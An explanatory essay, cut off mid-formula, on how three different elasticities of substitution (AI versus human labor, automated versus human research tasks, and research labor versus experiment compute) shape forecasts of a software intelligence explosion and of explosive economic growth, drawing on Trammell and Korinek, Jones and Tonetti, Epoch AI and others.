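# The different elasticities of substitution in arguments about AI acceleration, and how they are confused

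## What an elasticity of substitution measures, and why three of them matter

An elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production can replace another. The British economist John Hicks introduced it in 1932 for labor and capital, and it has since become central to an argument about artificial intelligence. AI systems now do part of the work of building better AI systems, and part of the economy's ordinary paid work. Some researchers expect these uses to reinforce themselves until AI research, or economic growth, runs many times faster than it does today. Others expect a bottleneck, in which AI makes some inputs very cheap but the inputs that stay scarce limit the pace.

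Much of the disagreement is about how well the cheap input can replace the scarce one, and that depends on which inputs are meant. The debate involves at least three pairs of inputs, each with its own elasticity. The first is AI and human workers in the production of goods and services. The second is the research tasks that AI can do and those that only people can do. The third is research labor, whether human or artificial, and the computing power ("compute") that experiments use.

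### From a bakery to a formula

Suppose a bakery uses both butter and margarine in its pastry. When butter becomes one percent more expensive relative to margarine, the bakery cuts its ratio of butter to margarine by three percent. Its elasticity of substitution between butter and margarine, in making pastry, is 3. Now suppose wages rise by one percent relative to the cost of renting ovens. The bakery can't replace much of its bakers' work with ovens, because ovens don't shape croissants. It might use a slightly better oven and slightly fewer hours of work, raising its ratio of ovens to bakers by 0.2 percent. Its elasticity of substitution between ovens and bakers is then 0.2.

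The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by one percent. Each σ applies to a particular pair of inputs and a particular product. The bakery has one σ for its fats and another for its ovens and bakers, and the first can't be used to estimate the second. σ also depends on the time allowed for adjustment. If wages are high, the bakery can replace much more labor with machines over ten years, as a new generation of machines arrives, than it can by next week.

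Economists usually work with a production function that keeps σ the same at every combination of inputs, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K and L are the amounts of the two inputs, and a is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much K matters relative to L. K and L originally stood for capital and labor, but they can be any two inputs. In writing about AI research, K is often a stock of chips and L a population of automated researchers. The exponent ρ (rho) is the substitution parameter.

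The link between ρ and σ comes from asking how a cost-conscious producer would respond to prices. Such a producer buys each input until the last unit of K and the last unit of L add output in proportion to what they cost. In the CES function, the ratio of what those last units add is (a/(1−a)) × (K/L)^(ρ−1). Setting this equal to the price ratio and solving for K/L shows that when K becomes one percent more expensive relative to L, the ratio K/L falls by 1/(1−ρ) percent. So

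σ = 1/(1−ρ), or equivalently ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Papers differ on which of the two they report. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of how economists model the subject, write ε for σ and define the same ρ as (ε−1)/ε. Other papers give only ρ. It is worth checking which one a paper uses, because a σ of 0.5 means the inputs are poor substitutes, while a ρ of 0.5 means a σ of 2, which makes them good substitutes.

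When σ is below 1, and ρ is therefore negative, economists call the inputs gross complements. Output depends mostly on whichever input is scarce, and production stops if either falls to zero. When σ is above 1, and ρ is between 0 and 1, the inputs are gross substitutes, and the abundant one can produce output on its own. At the extreme of ρ = 1, the formula becomes a weighted sum, in which one machine always replaces the same number of workers.

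In the borderline case, σ = 1, ρ is 0 and the formula would require dividing by zero. Economists instead use the function's limit as ρ approaches 0, Y = K^a × L^(1−a), which is called Cobb–Douglas. Production still needs some of both inputs, but increasing only one of them can raise output without limit. With a = 0.5 and K fixed, every hundredfold increase in L multiplies output by ten, no matter how large L already is.

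For each case, the table gives the factor by which output rises as L grows and K stays fixed, starting from one unit of each input with a = 0.5.

| ρ | σ | L × 10 | L × 100 | L × 10,000 | L without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

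In the column for a tenfold increase, the values for ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 are 2.8 and 3.2, which would be hard to tell apart in real data. For a ten-thousandfold increase in labor, the scale people have in mind when they imagine automated researchers, the same two rows differ by a factor of more than six. A small error in measuring σ near 1 can therefore become a very large error in a forecast.

### Where the ceiling comes from

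The last column of the table follows from a short calculation. Keep K fixed and let L grow. If ρ is negative, L^ρ is one divided by an ever larger number, so the labor term in the formula shrinks toward zero. Only the K term remains, and output approaches [aK^ρ]^(1/ρ), which equals a^(1/ρ) × K. If production started with one unit of each input, output started at 1 as well. The most that output can rise, when L becomes unlimited and K stays put, is therefore a factor of

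a^(1/ρ).

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the consequences of advanced AI, applies this ceiling to AI research with a = 0.5. The ceiling is about 6 at ρ = −0.4, 32 at ρ = −0.2, 102 at ρ = −0.15 and 1,024 at ρ = −0.1, and there is no ceiling at ρ = 0. Rounding ρ also changes the result. A σ of exactly 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43 and a ceiling of 5.0, while the usual shorthand of −0.4 gives 5.7, which tends to be printed as 6.

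The weight a deserves as much attention as ρ but usually gets less. At ρ = −0.4, lowering the fixed input's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 5.7 to about 20, while raising the weight to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to 2.4.

The ceiling also depends on the starting point. The formula a^(1/ρ) assumes that the producer initially has equal amounts of both inputs, in units that make the formula fit. If a producer instead starts with ten units of L for each unit of K, again with a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, its output can rise only by a further factor of 2.3, however much L it adds. In general, output can still rise by a factor of s^(1/ρ), where s is the fixed input's current share in the bracketed sum of the CES formula. Anyone who quotes a ceiling is therefore also assuming something about how scarce the fixed input is today.

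The same formula can also produce similar-sounding claims that mean very different things, depending on what Y stands for. Forethought uses Y for the pace of AI software progress, K for compute and L for the cognitive labor of AI researchers. A ceiling of 6 then limits progress to six times its current speed. Software keeps improving, though eventually more slowly, because ideas get harder to find. If Y is instead the output of the whole economy, the same ceiling limits the quantity of goods and services, and growth from that source would stop once output had risen sixfold.

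### Output elasticity

σ has a near-namesake. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define an elasticity as the percentage change in an output that a one-percent change in one input causes, with the other inputs held fixed. This is the output elasticity. If one percent more researchers bring half a percent more research, the output elasticity of researchers is 0.5. The definition involves only one input changing and says nothing about whether another could replace it.

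In the CES function, when K and L are equal, the output elasticity of L is 1−a, whatever the value of ρ. Every row of the table above therefore starts with an output elasticity of labor of 0.5. After a hundredfold increase in L, it falls to 0.14 at ρ = −0.4, stays at 0.5 under Cobb–Douglas, and rises to 0.91 at ρ = 0.5. σ governs how the output elasticity changes as the ratio of L to K changes. A laboratory could therefore know exactly how much one more researcher adds today without knowing whether a million more would run into a ceiling.

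Output elasticities are easier to estimate than σ. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory minimizes its costs, and doubling all inputs doubles research effort, the output elasticity of each input equals that input's share of spending. They can therefore be estimated from a single year's budget. Estimating σ requires data on how the shares or quantities respond when prices change, which a single budget doesn't contain.

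### Returns to research

The remaining number, r, comes from the theory of how ideas get produced. Most models of AI progress borrow an equation from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for technology in general:

new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here R is research input, A is the current level of technology, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, captures the diminishing returns to parallel work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of ideas by only about 40 percent, because people duplicate each other's efforts and get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × R^λ × A^(−β). With a constant research staff, this rate falls as technology advances.

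The returns to research are r = λ/β. In terms of software, r is the number of times that efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. It became important to the AI debate because of what happens when research input no longer has to come from people. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from an institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the argument in its simplest form. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, in the sense of how much research labor a given chip can supply. If AI does all the research, then research input is the stock of compute, c, multiplied by A. Putting c × A in place of R makes the growth rate of technology

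δ × c^λ × A^(λ−β).

The sign of λ−β determines whether software progress speeds up or slows down with no new chips. If λ exceeds β, so that r is above 1, each software improvement raises the growth rate. If r is below 1, each improvement lowers it. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with a computer that at first runs one automated researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computer runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. If the number of papers needed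 instead rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1.1. Within the toy model, infinitely many of them fit into the first eight months. Tripling the number of papers each time corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and raising it by half corresponds to an r of about 1.7.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) uses r for 1+λ−β, the exponent on A in the original equation once AI supplies the labor, rather than for λ/β. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ > β, but their values differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, Ord's r is 1.4 and λ/β is 3.

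This argument has no σ because AI labor is the only input to research. The threshold at r = 1 therefore holds only if AI does all of the research and nothing else limits it. Epoch AI notes in its own derivation that if progress also needs experiments, and software improvements do little to reduce the compute those experiments require, the simple model overstates the case for runaway progress. If labor and experiment compute are gross complements and compute stays fixed, R eventually reaches its ceiling and stops rising. From then on the growth rate is a constant times A^(−β), which falls as A rises, however large r is. A high σ does not make up for a low r either. With r below 1, research slows down even if it needs only AI labor. Published estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1.

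### Two kinds of explosion

The disputes concern two different events. The first, which r bears on most directly, is a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with the stock of compute held fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then builds better systems. It lists limits on data and on compute for experiments among the things that could slow the loop.

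Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formal version. It holds the number of human researchers and the stock of compute constant, and requires that the growth rate of technology keep rising by a sustained proportion as technology advances, so a brief spurt does not count. Cunningham and colleagues use "explosion" only for the stronger case in which capabilities would reach infinity in finite time, and call the weaker condition "self-sustaining acceleration". Ord shows that the weaker condition can hold without the stronger one. If technology grows at the rate A × log(A), it outruns every exponential curve but never reaches a vertical asymptote. In Jones's equation with a fixed r above 1, acceleration always ends in an asymptote, which is probably why the distinction is easy to miss.

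Explosive economic growth is a rise in the growth rate of total output far above its historical range. Trammell and Korinek put the growth of labor-augmenting technology in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution at about 2 percent a year. In their review, the decisive change is in the production of ordinary goods. Once machines are gross substitutes for workers there, including in making more machines, capital can expand output on its own. In the extreme case of perfect substitution, the growth rate depends on how many machines a machine can build in a year. Growth would speed up even if machine technology never improved, so the speedup does not require a software intelligence explosion.

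Conversely, algorithms could improve faster and faster while economic output hardly changed. Cunningham and colleagues separate the AI capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broader capabilities that raise economic output, and only the narrow ones need to feed back into research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, likewise cite work on whether an intelligence explosion would also make economic output explode, and treat that question as separate from their own, which concerns compute. The two can be confused because economists use the same research equation, with the same letters, for the technology of a whole economy and for AI software. The r of an economy and the r of AI software are different numbers, so a value for one does not carry over to the other.

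Both elasticities within AI research matter for the software explosion, but at different stages. The elasticity between research tasks matters while people still do some of them, since unautomated work can hold back the rest. Once AI can do every task, that constraint disappears, but the need for experiments may remain. The two are easy to confuse partly because "compute" can mean different things. The compute in Tadepalli's model is inference compute, the chips that run AI workers, and he states that the model does not cover bottlenecks in compute for experiments or for training new systems. His σ is an elasticity between tasks.

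| Elasticity of substitution | The two inputs | What they produce | Outcome it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy elasticity, σ_Y | AI (or the capital that runs it) and human labor | Goods and services | Explosive economic growth |
| Task elasticity, σ_T | Research tasks done by AI and research tasks only humans can do | AI research | Software intelligence explosion, while automation is partial |
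| Compute elasticity, σ_C | Research labor, human or AI, and experiment compute | AI research | Software intelligence explosion, even after full automation of research labor |

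## Between AI and human labor in the economy

The economy elasticity, σ_Y, matters for growth because AI capital and human labor accumulate differently. An economy can turn part of this year's output into more chips, data centers and robots for next year, but not into more adult workers. If machines replace workers easily enough, accumulating AI capital can sustain growth by itself. Otherwise, the size and skill of the workforce limit output.

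### Growth with a fixed workforce

Both outcomes follow from the production function in Trammell and Korinek's survey, which attaches a productivity term to each input:

Y = [a(mK)^ρ + (1−a)(hL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the stock of capital, including the capital that runs AI, and L is the human workforce. The term m measures how productive a unit of capital is, and h how productive a worker is. To isolate what σ_Y does, hold L, m and h all constant, so that research contributes nothing and only K can change. Each year the economy invests a fraction s of its output in new capital and loses a fraction d of the old capital to wear. Capital then grows at the rate

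s × (Y/K) − d.

So the question is what happens to Y/K, the output per unit of capital, as capital piles up. Dividing the production function by K gives

Y/K = [a × m^ρ + (1−a)(hL/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The ratio hL/K shrinks toward zero as K grows. When σ_Y is above 1, ρ is positive, so the labor term vanishes and Y/K falls only as far as m × a^(1/ρ). This floor, v, is what a unit of capital can produce with almost no human help. If s × v is larger than d, capital and output keep growing, at a rate that settles at s × v − d, even with no new ideas and a constant workforce.

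When σ_Y is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labor term grows without bound as hL/K shrinks, and Y/K falls toward zero. Eventually the year's investment only replaces worn-out machines, and growth stops. Output cannot exceed (1−a)^(1/ρ) × hL. For a given workforce L, only labor-augmenting technology, a higher h, can raise that limit, which is why Trammell and Korinek attribute past growth to it.

A σ_Y above 1 does not guarantee fast growth. Suppose the economy invests 20 percent of its output and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. A dollar of capital today produces about 33 cents of output a year, with people's help. If machines could produce the same 33 cents without people, output would grow by less than 2 percent a year. It would grow by 10 percent if they produced 75 cents, and by 15 percent if they produced a full dollar. The elasticity determines whether capital can sustain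 growth alone, while v and the investment rate determine how fast that growth is. For the growth rate to keep rising, m has to keep rising, as it does when robots get better at building robots and so copy themselves faster each year.

σ_Y also determines what happens to the labor share, the part of total income that workers receive. In the CES function it equals (1−a)(hL/Y)^ρ. As capital raises Y relative to hL, the share falls to zero when ρ is positive and rises toward 1 when ρ is negative. A labor share falling to zero does not mean falling wages. The wage is proportional to Y^(1−ρ) when L and h are fixed, so with ρ = 0.5 a hundredfold rise in output brings a tenfold rise in wages. Workers would be ten times richer and receive a tenth of their former share of income. Only under perfect substitution, ρ = 1, does the wage stand still.

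Trammell and Korinek describe one way wages can fall. Some capital equips workers and some replaces them. When robots improve enough, owners move capital from workers' equipment into robots, which leaves each worker with less to work with. In their example, if equipment receives a third of the income in the sector that employs people, wages fall unless workers' own productivity grows at least half as fast as robots' productivity.

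A single elasticity for the whole economy can also hide differences between industries. Suppose machines can build machines without people, but haircuts and nursing still need people. The stock of machines then multiplies quickly, but if machines and workers are gross complements in producing consumer goods, consumption is still limited by the workforce. If σ is exactly 1 in that sector, consumption grows quickly and workers keep a constant share of income, but Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it requires such an exact value.

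Once labor no longer limits growth, land, energy and minerals could. Natural resources currently receive under 5 percent of income, and Trammell and Korinek doubt they will limit growth soon. They treat natural resources as a Cobb–Douglas input, which slows growth without capping it. In today's economy, where capital receives about a third of income, each percentage point of technology growth brings about 1.5 points of output growth. If machines received 95 percent and land 5 percent, each point would bring 20. But a fixed resource that is a gross complement would eventually stop growth, as scarce labor does.

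### From one labor input to many tasks

The formula so far treats labor as a single input, but firms replace people at particular tasks, such as threshing, then spot-welding, then payroll. The economist Joseph Zeira built a growth model on this observation in 1998, and Aghion, Jones and Jones extended it to AI in their 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They suggest that AI may be the next phase of the automation under way since the Industrial Revolution.

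Output in the model comes from a large number of tasks, combined in a CES function with ρ below zero, so the tasks are gross complements. Machines can do a fraction b of them. In those tasks a machine replaces a worker perfectly, and in the rest only people will do. If machines are plentiful, people leave the automated tasks altogether. Capital spreads evenly over its share of tasks and labor over the remainder, which gives

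Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1−b)(L/(1−b))^ρ]^(1/ρ).

With b fixed, this is an ordinary CES function of K and L. The b terms change the weights, but the exponent ρ is the one that governs substitution between tasks. So σ_Y equals the elasticity between tasks, even though machines and people are perfect substitutes in every task that machines can do. A demonstration that AI can fully replace a worker at some job therefore reveals little about σ_Y. (These are the tasks of the whole economy, not the research tasks of σ_T.)

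Suppose, for example, that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 (ρ = −1), machines can do half the tasks, and there is one unit each of capital and labor. Output is then 2, and unlimited capital would raise it to at most 4. If machines become able to do three-quarters of the tasks, unlimited capital would raise output to 16, because the same workers concentrate on half as many tasks and those tasks are a smaller part of production. With only one unit of capital, output stays at 2 because there aren't enough machines to take over all the newly automatable tasks, and people keep doing some of them.

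In that last situation, machines and workers are perfect substitutes at the margin, because an extra machine takes over work that a person is doing. Trammell and Korinek cite a result by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that if automation permanently outpaces the supply of capital, the economy is therefore in the regime of capital-driven growth, even before machines can do everything.

The automated fraction b also responds to prices. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a firm uses a machine for a task when the machine does more of that task per dollar than a worker does. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, the ratio of capital to labor rises for two reasons. Buyers shift toward the output of tasks done by machines, to a degree that depends on the elasticity between tasks. Firms also switch some tasks from workers to machines. The aggregate elasticity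 includes both responses, so it is higher than the elasticity between tasks whenever firms have time to reassign work.

The aggregate elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ_Y) can be much higher than the elasticity between tasks. In the baseline version of Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them, and capital's share of income settles at about 37 percent as automation proceeds. In the limit that share doesn't depend on the price of machines relative to wages, so the ratio of capital to labor moves one for one with relative prices. This makes the long-run σ_Y equal to 1, the Cobb–Douglas case. The exact value depends on an assumption about how quickly machines' advantage fades from the easiest task to the hardest, which we can test against history only for tasks already automated.

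### Short-run estimates, long-run estimates and income shares

The task model explains much of the spread in measured elasticities of substitution between capital and labor. In the first year or two after wages change, firms use existing machines a little more intensively but leave most tasks with the same workers or machines, so a study of that period measures something close to the elasticity between tasks. Over decades, firms redesign production and reassign tasks between workers and machines, and long-run estimates include the effect of that reassignment. Both estimates are valid, but a forecast for the 2040s needs the long-run one.

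Jones and Tonetti cite several estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor: a median of around 0.5 in surveys, 0.4 to 0.5 from Alwyn Young, and 0.5 to 0.7 from Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. They reason that since these aggregate figures include some reassignment of tasks, the elasticity between tasks must be 0.5 or lower. That inference seems sound, but a short-run estimate of 0.5 is a poor guide to how far capital could replace labor after 30 years of redesign.

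Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, give another reason for the response to lag. Firms need organizational capital, such as new procedures and job designs and retrained managers, before cheap AI is of much use to them. While they build it, they use less AI than its price would justify, so an estimate made during the transition understates the eventual substitution.

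In their framework, income shares are also evidence about σ_Y. If firms minimize costs under a CES function, the ratio of AI capital's income to labor's income changes by (σ_Y − 1) percent for every one percent that wages rise relative to the rental price of AI capital. If that price halves relative to wages, the income ratio doubles when σ_Y is 2 but falls by about 30 percent when σ_Y is 0.5, because firms add too little AI capital to make up for the lower price. A rising AI share of income in the years ahead would thus be a sign of gross substitution.

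Computers offer a precedent for AI. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent, while a chip came to hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. In their reading, an elasticity below 1 predicts this pattern. In a set of slides, Charles Jones distinguishes two forces. Automating new tasks raises capital's share, and improving the machines for tasks already automated lowers it when tasks are complements. If the elasticity were above 1, both forces would have raised the share, so its net fall since 2000 is fairly strong evidence against gross substitution between computers and labor.

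It is less clear whether this applies to AI. The computers in that series mostly did narrow tasks such as calculating and storing records, and an AI system that can take on new tasks without new software might change b much faster. Bontadini and colleagues also warn that a few frontier developers dominate investment in AI capital, so a measured share would mostly describe substitution inside those firms. And because companies rent AI through cloud services, the national accounts often record the cost as an ordinary purchase and don't count the capital used in the industries that rent it.

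### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti make the most detailed attempt to turn an elasticity below 1 into a forecast, though they call their draft very preliminary and expect its numbers to change. They call tasks "weak links" because output can't exceed what the slowest essential task allows. Their forecast uses their baseline elasticity between tasks, 0.5, though they repeat the historical analysis with values from 0 to 0.75.

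Jones and Tonetti start with a puzzle in US growth from 1950 to 2023. Total factor productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of capital and labor, grew by 1.2 percent a year. Splitting this growth between the two inputs in the usual way implies that labor became 2.4 percent more productive each year and capital 1.2 percent less productive, even though machines clearly didn't get worse. In the task model, automation spreads the capital stock over more tasks, leaving less for each automated task, while workers move into fewer tasks, putting more workers on each. After removing this effect, Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved at their own tasks at least 6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

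They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept doing only the tasks they already did in 1950. Machines would still have improved at the same pace, but their share of income would have shrunk to under 1 percent, compared with the actual 42 percent. Productivity growth would have been at least 1.5 percentage points lower, more than the entire actual growth rate. In this account, growth came from repeatedly moving tasks from slowly improving human labor to machines.

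Jones and Tonetti point out that the measure of automation is the weakest part of the exercise. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list a sector's tasks and estimate what fraction machines did at each date. For private business, the estimates were a third in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, freezing it would have eliminated 45 percent of productivity growth rather than all of it.

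The same elasticity limits what automation can add from here. If AI did some set of tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where s is the share of income those tasks receive today and σ is the elasticity between tasks. This is the ceiling from the CES function again, written in terms of income shares. Software receives about 2 percent of US income, so perfect software automation adds about 2 percent to output at σ = 0.5. If cognitive work receives a third, automating all of it adds 50 percent. The second result is sensitive to σ: the gain is 14 percent at σ = 0.25 and 238 percent at σ = 0.75.

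Jones and Tonetti's forecast lets the automated fraction of tasks grow and lets new ideas improve both machines and people. Growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but output per person is only 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. They run three versions, which are almost identical until about the end of the century. In the long run, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, stagnates at about 0.5 percent a year if 3 percent of tasks are never automated, and explodes more slowly if the automated fraction approaches 100 percent without reaching it.

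The slowness depends heavily on σ. In a simplified version of the model with σ = 0.5, Jones and Tonetti calculate that income would take 178 years to become infinite. Changing only σ in their formulas gives about 73 years at σ = 0.6 and nearly 700 at σ = 0.4. These figures only illustrate how sensitive the result is, since a different σ would also require a new fit to past income shares. But few of the estimates above could rule out either 0.4 or 0.6.

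σ isn't the only thing that drives the result. When Jones and Tonetti raise research productivity once by 25 percent, the gain after 20 years goes from 4 percent to 22 percent with the elasticity unchanged. This complicates the explanation by Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, who attributes the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI executives largely to economists' belief in weak links. An optimist could accept 0.5 and still expect much faster growth, simply by doubting that AI will automate tasks at the historical pace.

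The model uses the 0.5 for both goods and ideas, but the figure isn't really suited to both, because none of the estimates behind it come from research. The model treats research as spending part of the economy's final output, so research has the same elasticity as making cars or running shops. This also means that automation reaches research and everything else at the same pace. That may be wrong for AI. Trammell and Korinek cite a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues that ranks scientists and researchers as the most exposed to language models of 11 job groups.

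Trammell and Korinek distinguish the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in research from the elasticity in production. In one of their cases, capital and labor are gross substitutes in research but gross complements in production. With the returns to research that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy, about one-third, this combination raises long-run growth from a third of the rate of population growth to half of it. Trammell and Korinek expect a period of faster growth before then, as capital moves into research. So a high elasticity in research need not bring explosive growth when the elasticity in production is low. The elasticity that Jones and Tonetti use could be too high or too low for research, and their growth accounting cannot determine which.

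### Remote work as a stand-in for AI

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, used the sudden shift to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic to estimate the elasticity of substitution between tasks that people can do remotely and tasks that need someone on site. He assumed that AI would be able to do the remote tasks, which made up 34 percent of the economy's tasks by a language model's classification. He fitted a CES function to US data from 2008 onward, which gave an elasticity of around 12, and took 10 as his optimistic value.

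The elasticity affects the model's results more than any other assumption. If AI multiplies the remote workforce by a thousand, output rises about 300-fold at an elasticity of 10. At the model's pessimistic value of 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1.5 to 3, depending on how freely displaced workers can move into on-site jobs.

A published comment on the model shows that even a correct estimate of 10 wouldn't justify the larger number. Suppose the economy consists of an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm. Each needs both remote and on-site work, in different proportions, and can't easily replace one with the other. Consumers, however, switch readily between the two firms' products. The economy-wide elasticity is a weighted average of the high elasticity between products and the low ones inside the firms, and it can start near 10. As remote work gets cheaper, consumers buy more accounting,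 and output rises fast. But on-site work makes up a growing share of the cost of both products, so the low elasticities inside the firms gain weight and the average falls below 1. In one version, the elasticity starts slightly above 10, and output still levels off at about 2.3 times its initial value. In another, output grows 50-fold before it reaches its limit.

σ_Y can rise or fall. It rises over time as firms automate more tasks. If production methods stay the same, it falls as AI labor increases, because whatever AI can't do becomes the main expense. The forecasts that interest people most multiply AI labor by a thousand within a few years. A constant elasticity is a bad assumption for them because the increase is huge and firms have little time to automate more tasks.

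The estimate of 10 is unreliable because the tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to move, so they are weak evidence about surgery or cleaning, and because government stimulus held up spending at the same time. The pessimistic value of 0.5 is weak too, since it goes back to a rough guess about how consumers substitute between food and other goods, in a study of inflation policy in developing countries. Some estimates of how US industries substitute between one another's products are much closer to zero, so 0.5 is not a lower bound.

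### The dispute over double-digit growth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could bring growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and others in the industry have named higher figures. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider rates above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They still expect AI capabilities to keep exploding, and they say that standard growth theory does not rule out an economy that doubles every year.

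They object that the theory produces such growth only if five assumptions all hold. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what AI automates. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value. Finally, automated research has to make technology improve explosively.

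The assumption about spending is closest to the argument over σ_Y. When AI makes some goods very cheap, consumers may buy only a little more of them and spend most of the savings on what AI hasn't made cheaper, including scarce physical goods and services in which a person is part of the product. Korinek expects people to remain in demand for some of these, such as childcare, sports and religious services. The goods AI automates then become a small part of the economy, much as computers' share of income shrank. This effect also depends on how consumers substitute between finished goods, which an elasticity between tasks inside a factory doesn't measure.

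Moll and Imas also recommend estimating how much richer a country will be in 15 years before giving a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich means growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich means 16.6 percent. People often underestimate what high growth rates imply, because 15 percent a year sounds like a modest improvement on 2 percent. The exercise corrects this mistake, but it doesn't show that a tenfold rise is impossible.

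Moll has also bet on the question. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Moll and Ho lose if US output per person grows by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The odds favor them if the chance of such a year is below 20 percent, so accepting the bet doesn't require the near-certainty that Moll and Imas express. Moll and Imas's essay also concerns a lower growth rate, 10 percent, over a longer period.

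The best reply is that not all five assumptions have to hold. The growth from capital accumulation derived at the start of this section does not require automated research. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines also keep improving, a falling saving rate would prevent accelerating growth only if people became ever less willing to postpone consumption. Economy-wide automation may also be unnecessary. In simulations with default settings in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth exceeds 20 percent a year once AI has automated about 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and 30 percent a year once it has automated 50 to 70 percent.

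Each part of the reply has a gap. At current rates of investment, growth without new technology reaches double digits only if a dollar of machines can produce about 75 cents of output a year without people. Getting from 33 cents to 75 would probably take a great deal of research. Trammell and Korinek's result on saving assumes that the economy sells whatever it can produce, which is part of what Moll and Imas doubt. The Epoch AI simulations depend on an assumption about how quickly AI spreads, and no one has yet observed that speed.

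Still, the 30 percent figure is less strange than it sounds, and it shows where the two sides differ. In the task model with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks (the weak-links value), automating 30 percent of the tasks that people now do lets the same workforce concentrate on the remaining 70 percent. Once enough capital is in place, output rises by a factor of (1/0.7)^2, or about 2. Spread over 15 years, that is growth of just under 5 percent a year, close to the baseline that Moll and Imas prefer. Over four years, it is almost 20 percent a year. The two cases have the same elasticity and differ only in how fast businesses can hand over the work and build the machines to do it.

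## Between automated and unautomated tasks within research

AI research includes choosing questions, designing experiments, writing and debugging code, and interpreting results. AI systems can do some of these tasks, and people still have to do the rest. The task elasticity, σ_T, measures how easily more work on the automated tasks can make up for a shortage of work on the others. If σ_T is low, a laboratory with unlimited coding still has to wait for its people to decide what to code.

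Charles Jones's research equation cannot represent this problem because it treats research input as a single number, R, which a laboratory can raise by hiring better researchers or just more of them. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. He therefore replaces R with the output of the task model that Aghion, Jones and Jones applied to the whole economy.

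### What AI and people can produce together

In Tadepalli's version, a laboratory has L researchers, who can do any task, and a fixed stock Z of inference compute, the chips that run AI workers. He defines capability, α, as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, ν, as the work that each unit of compute does on those tasks. Effective compute, X = νZ, is measured in human researchers, so if X is 1,000, the chips do as much work on the automated tasks as 1,000 people would.

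As in the model of the whole economy, AI and people replace each other perfectly within an automated task, while the tasks themselves are gross complements (σ_T is below 1). A laboratory that wants as much research as possible, and has plenty of effective compute, moves its people out of the automated tasks, so each automated task receives X/α and each of the others receives L/(1−α). Research capacity is then

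R = [α^(1/σ_T) × X^ρ + (1−α)^(1/σ_T) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ_T.

With unlimited effective compute, only the human term remains, as in the earlier ceiling calculation. This is the human-bottleneck limit, the most research that the laboratory can do at a given α:

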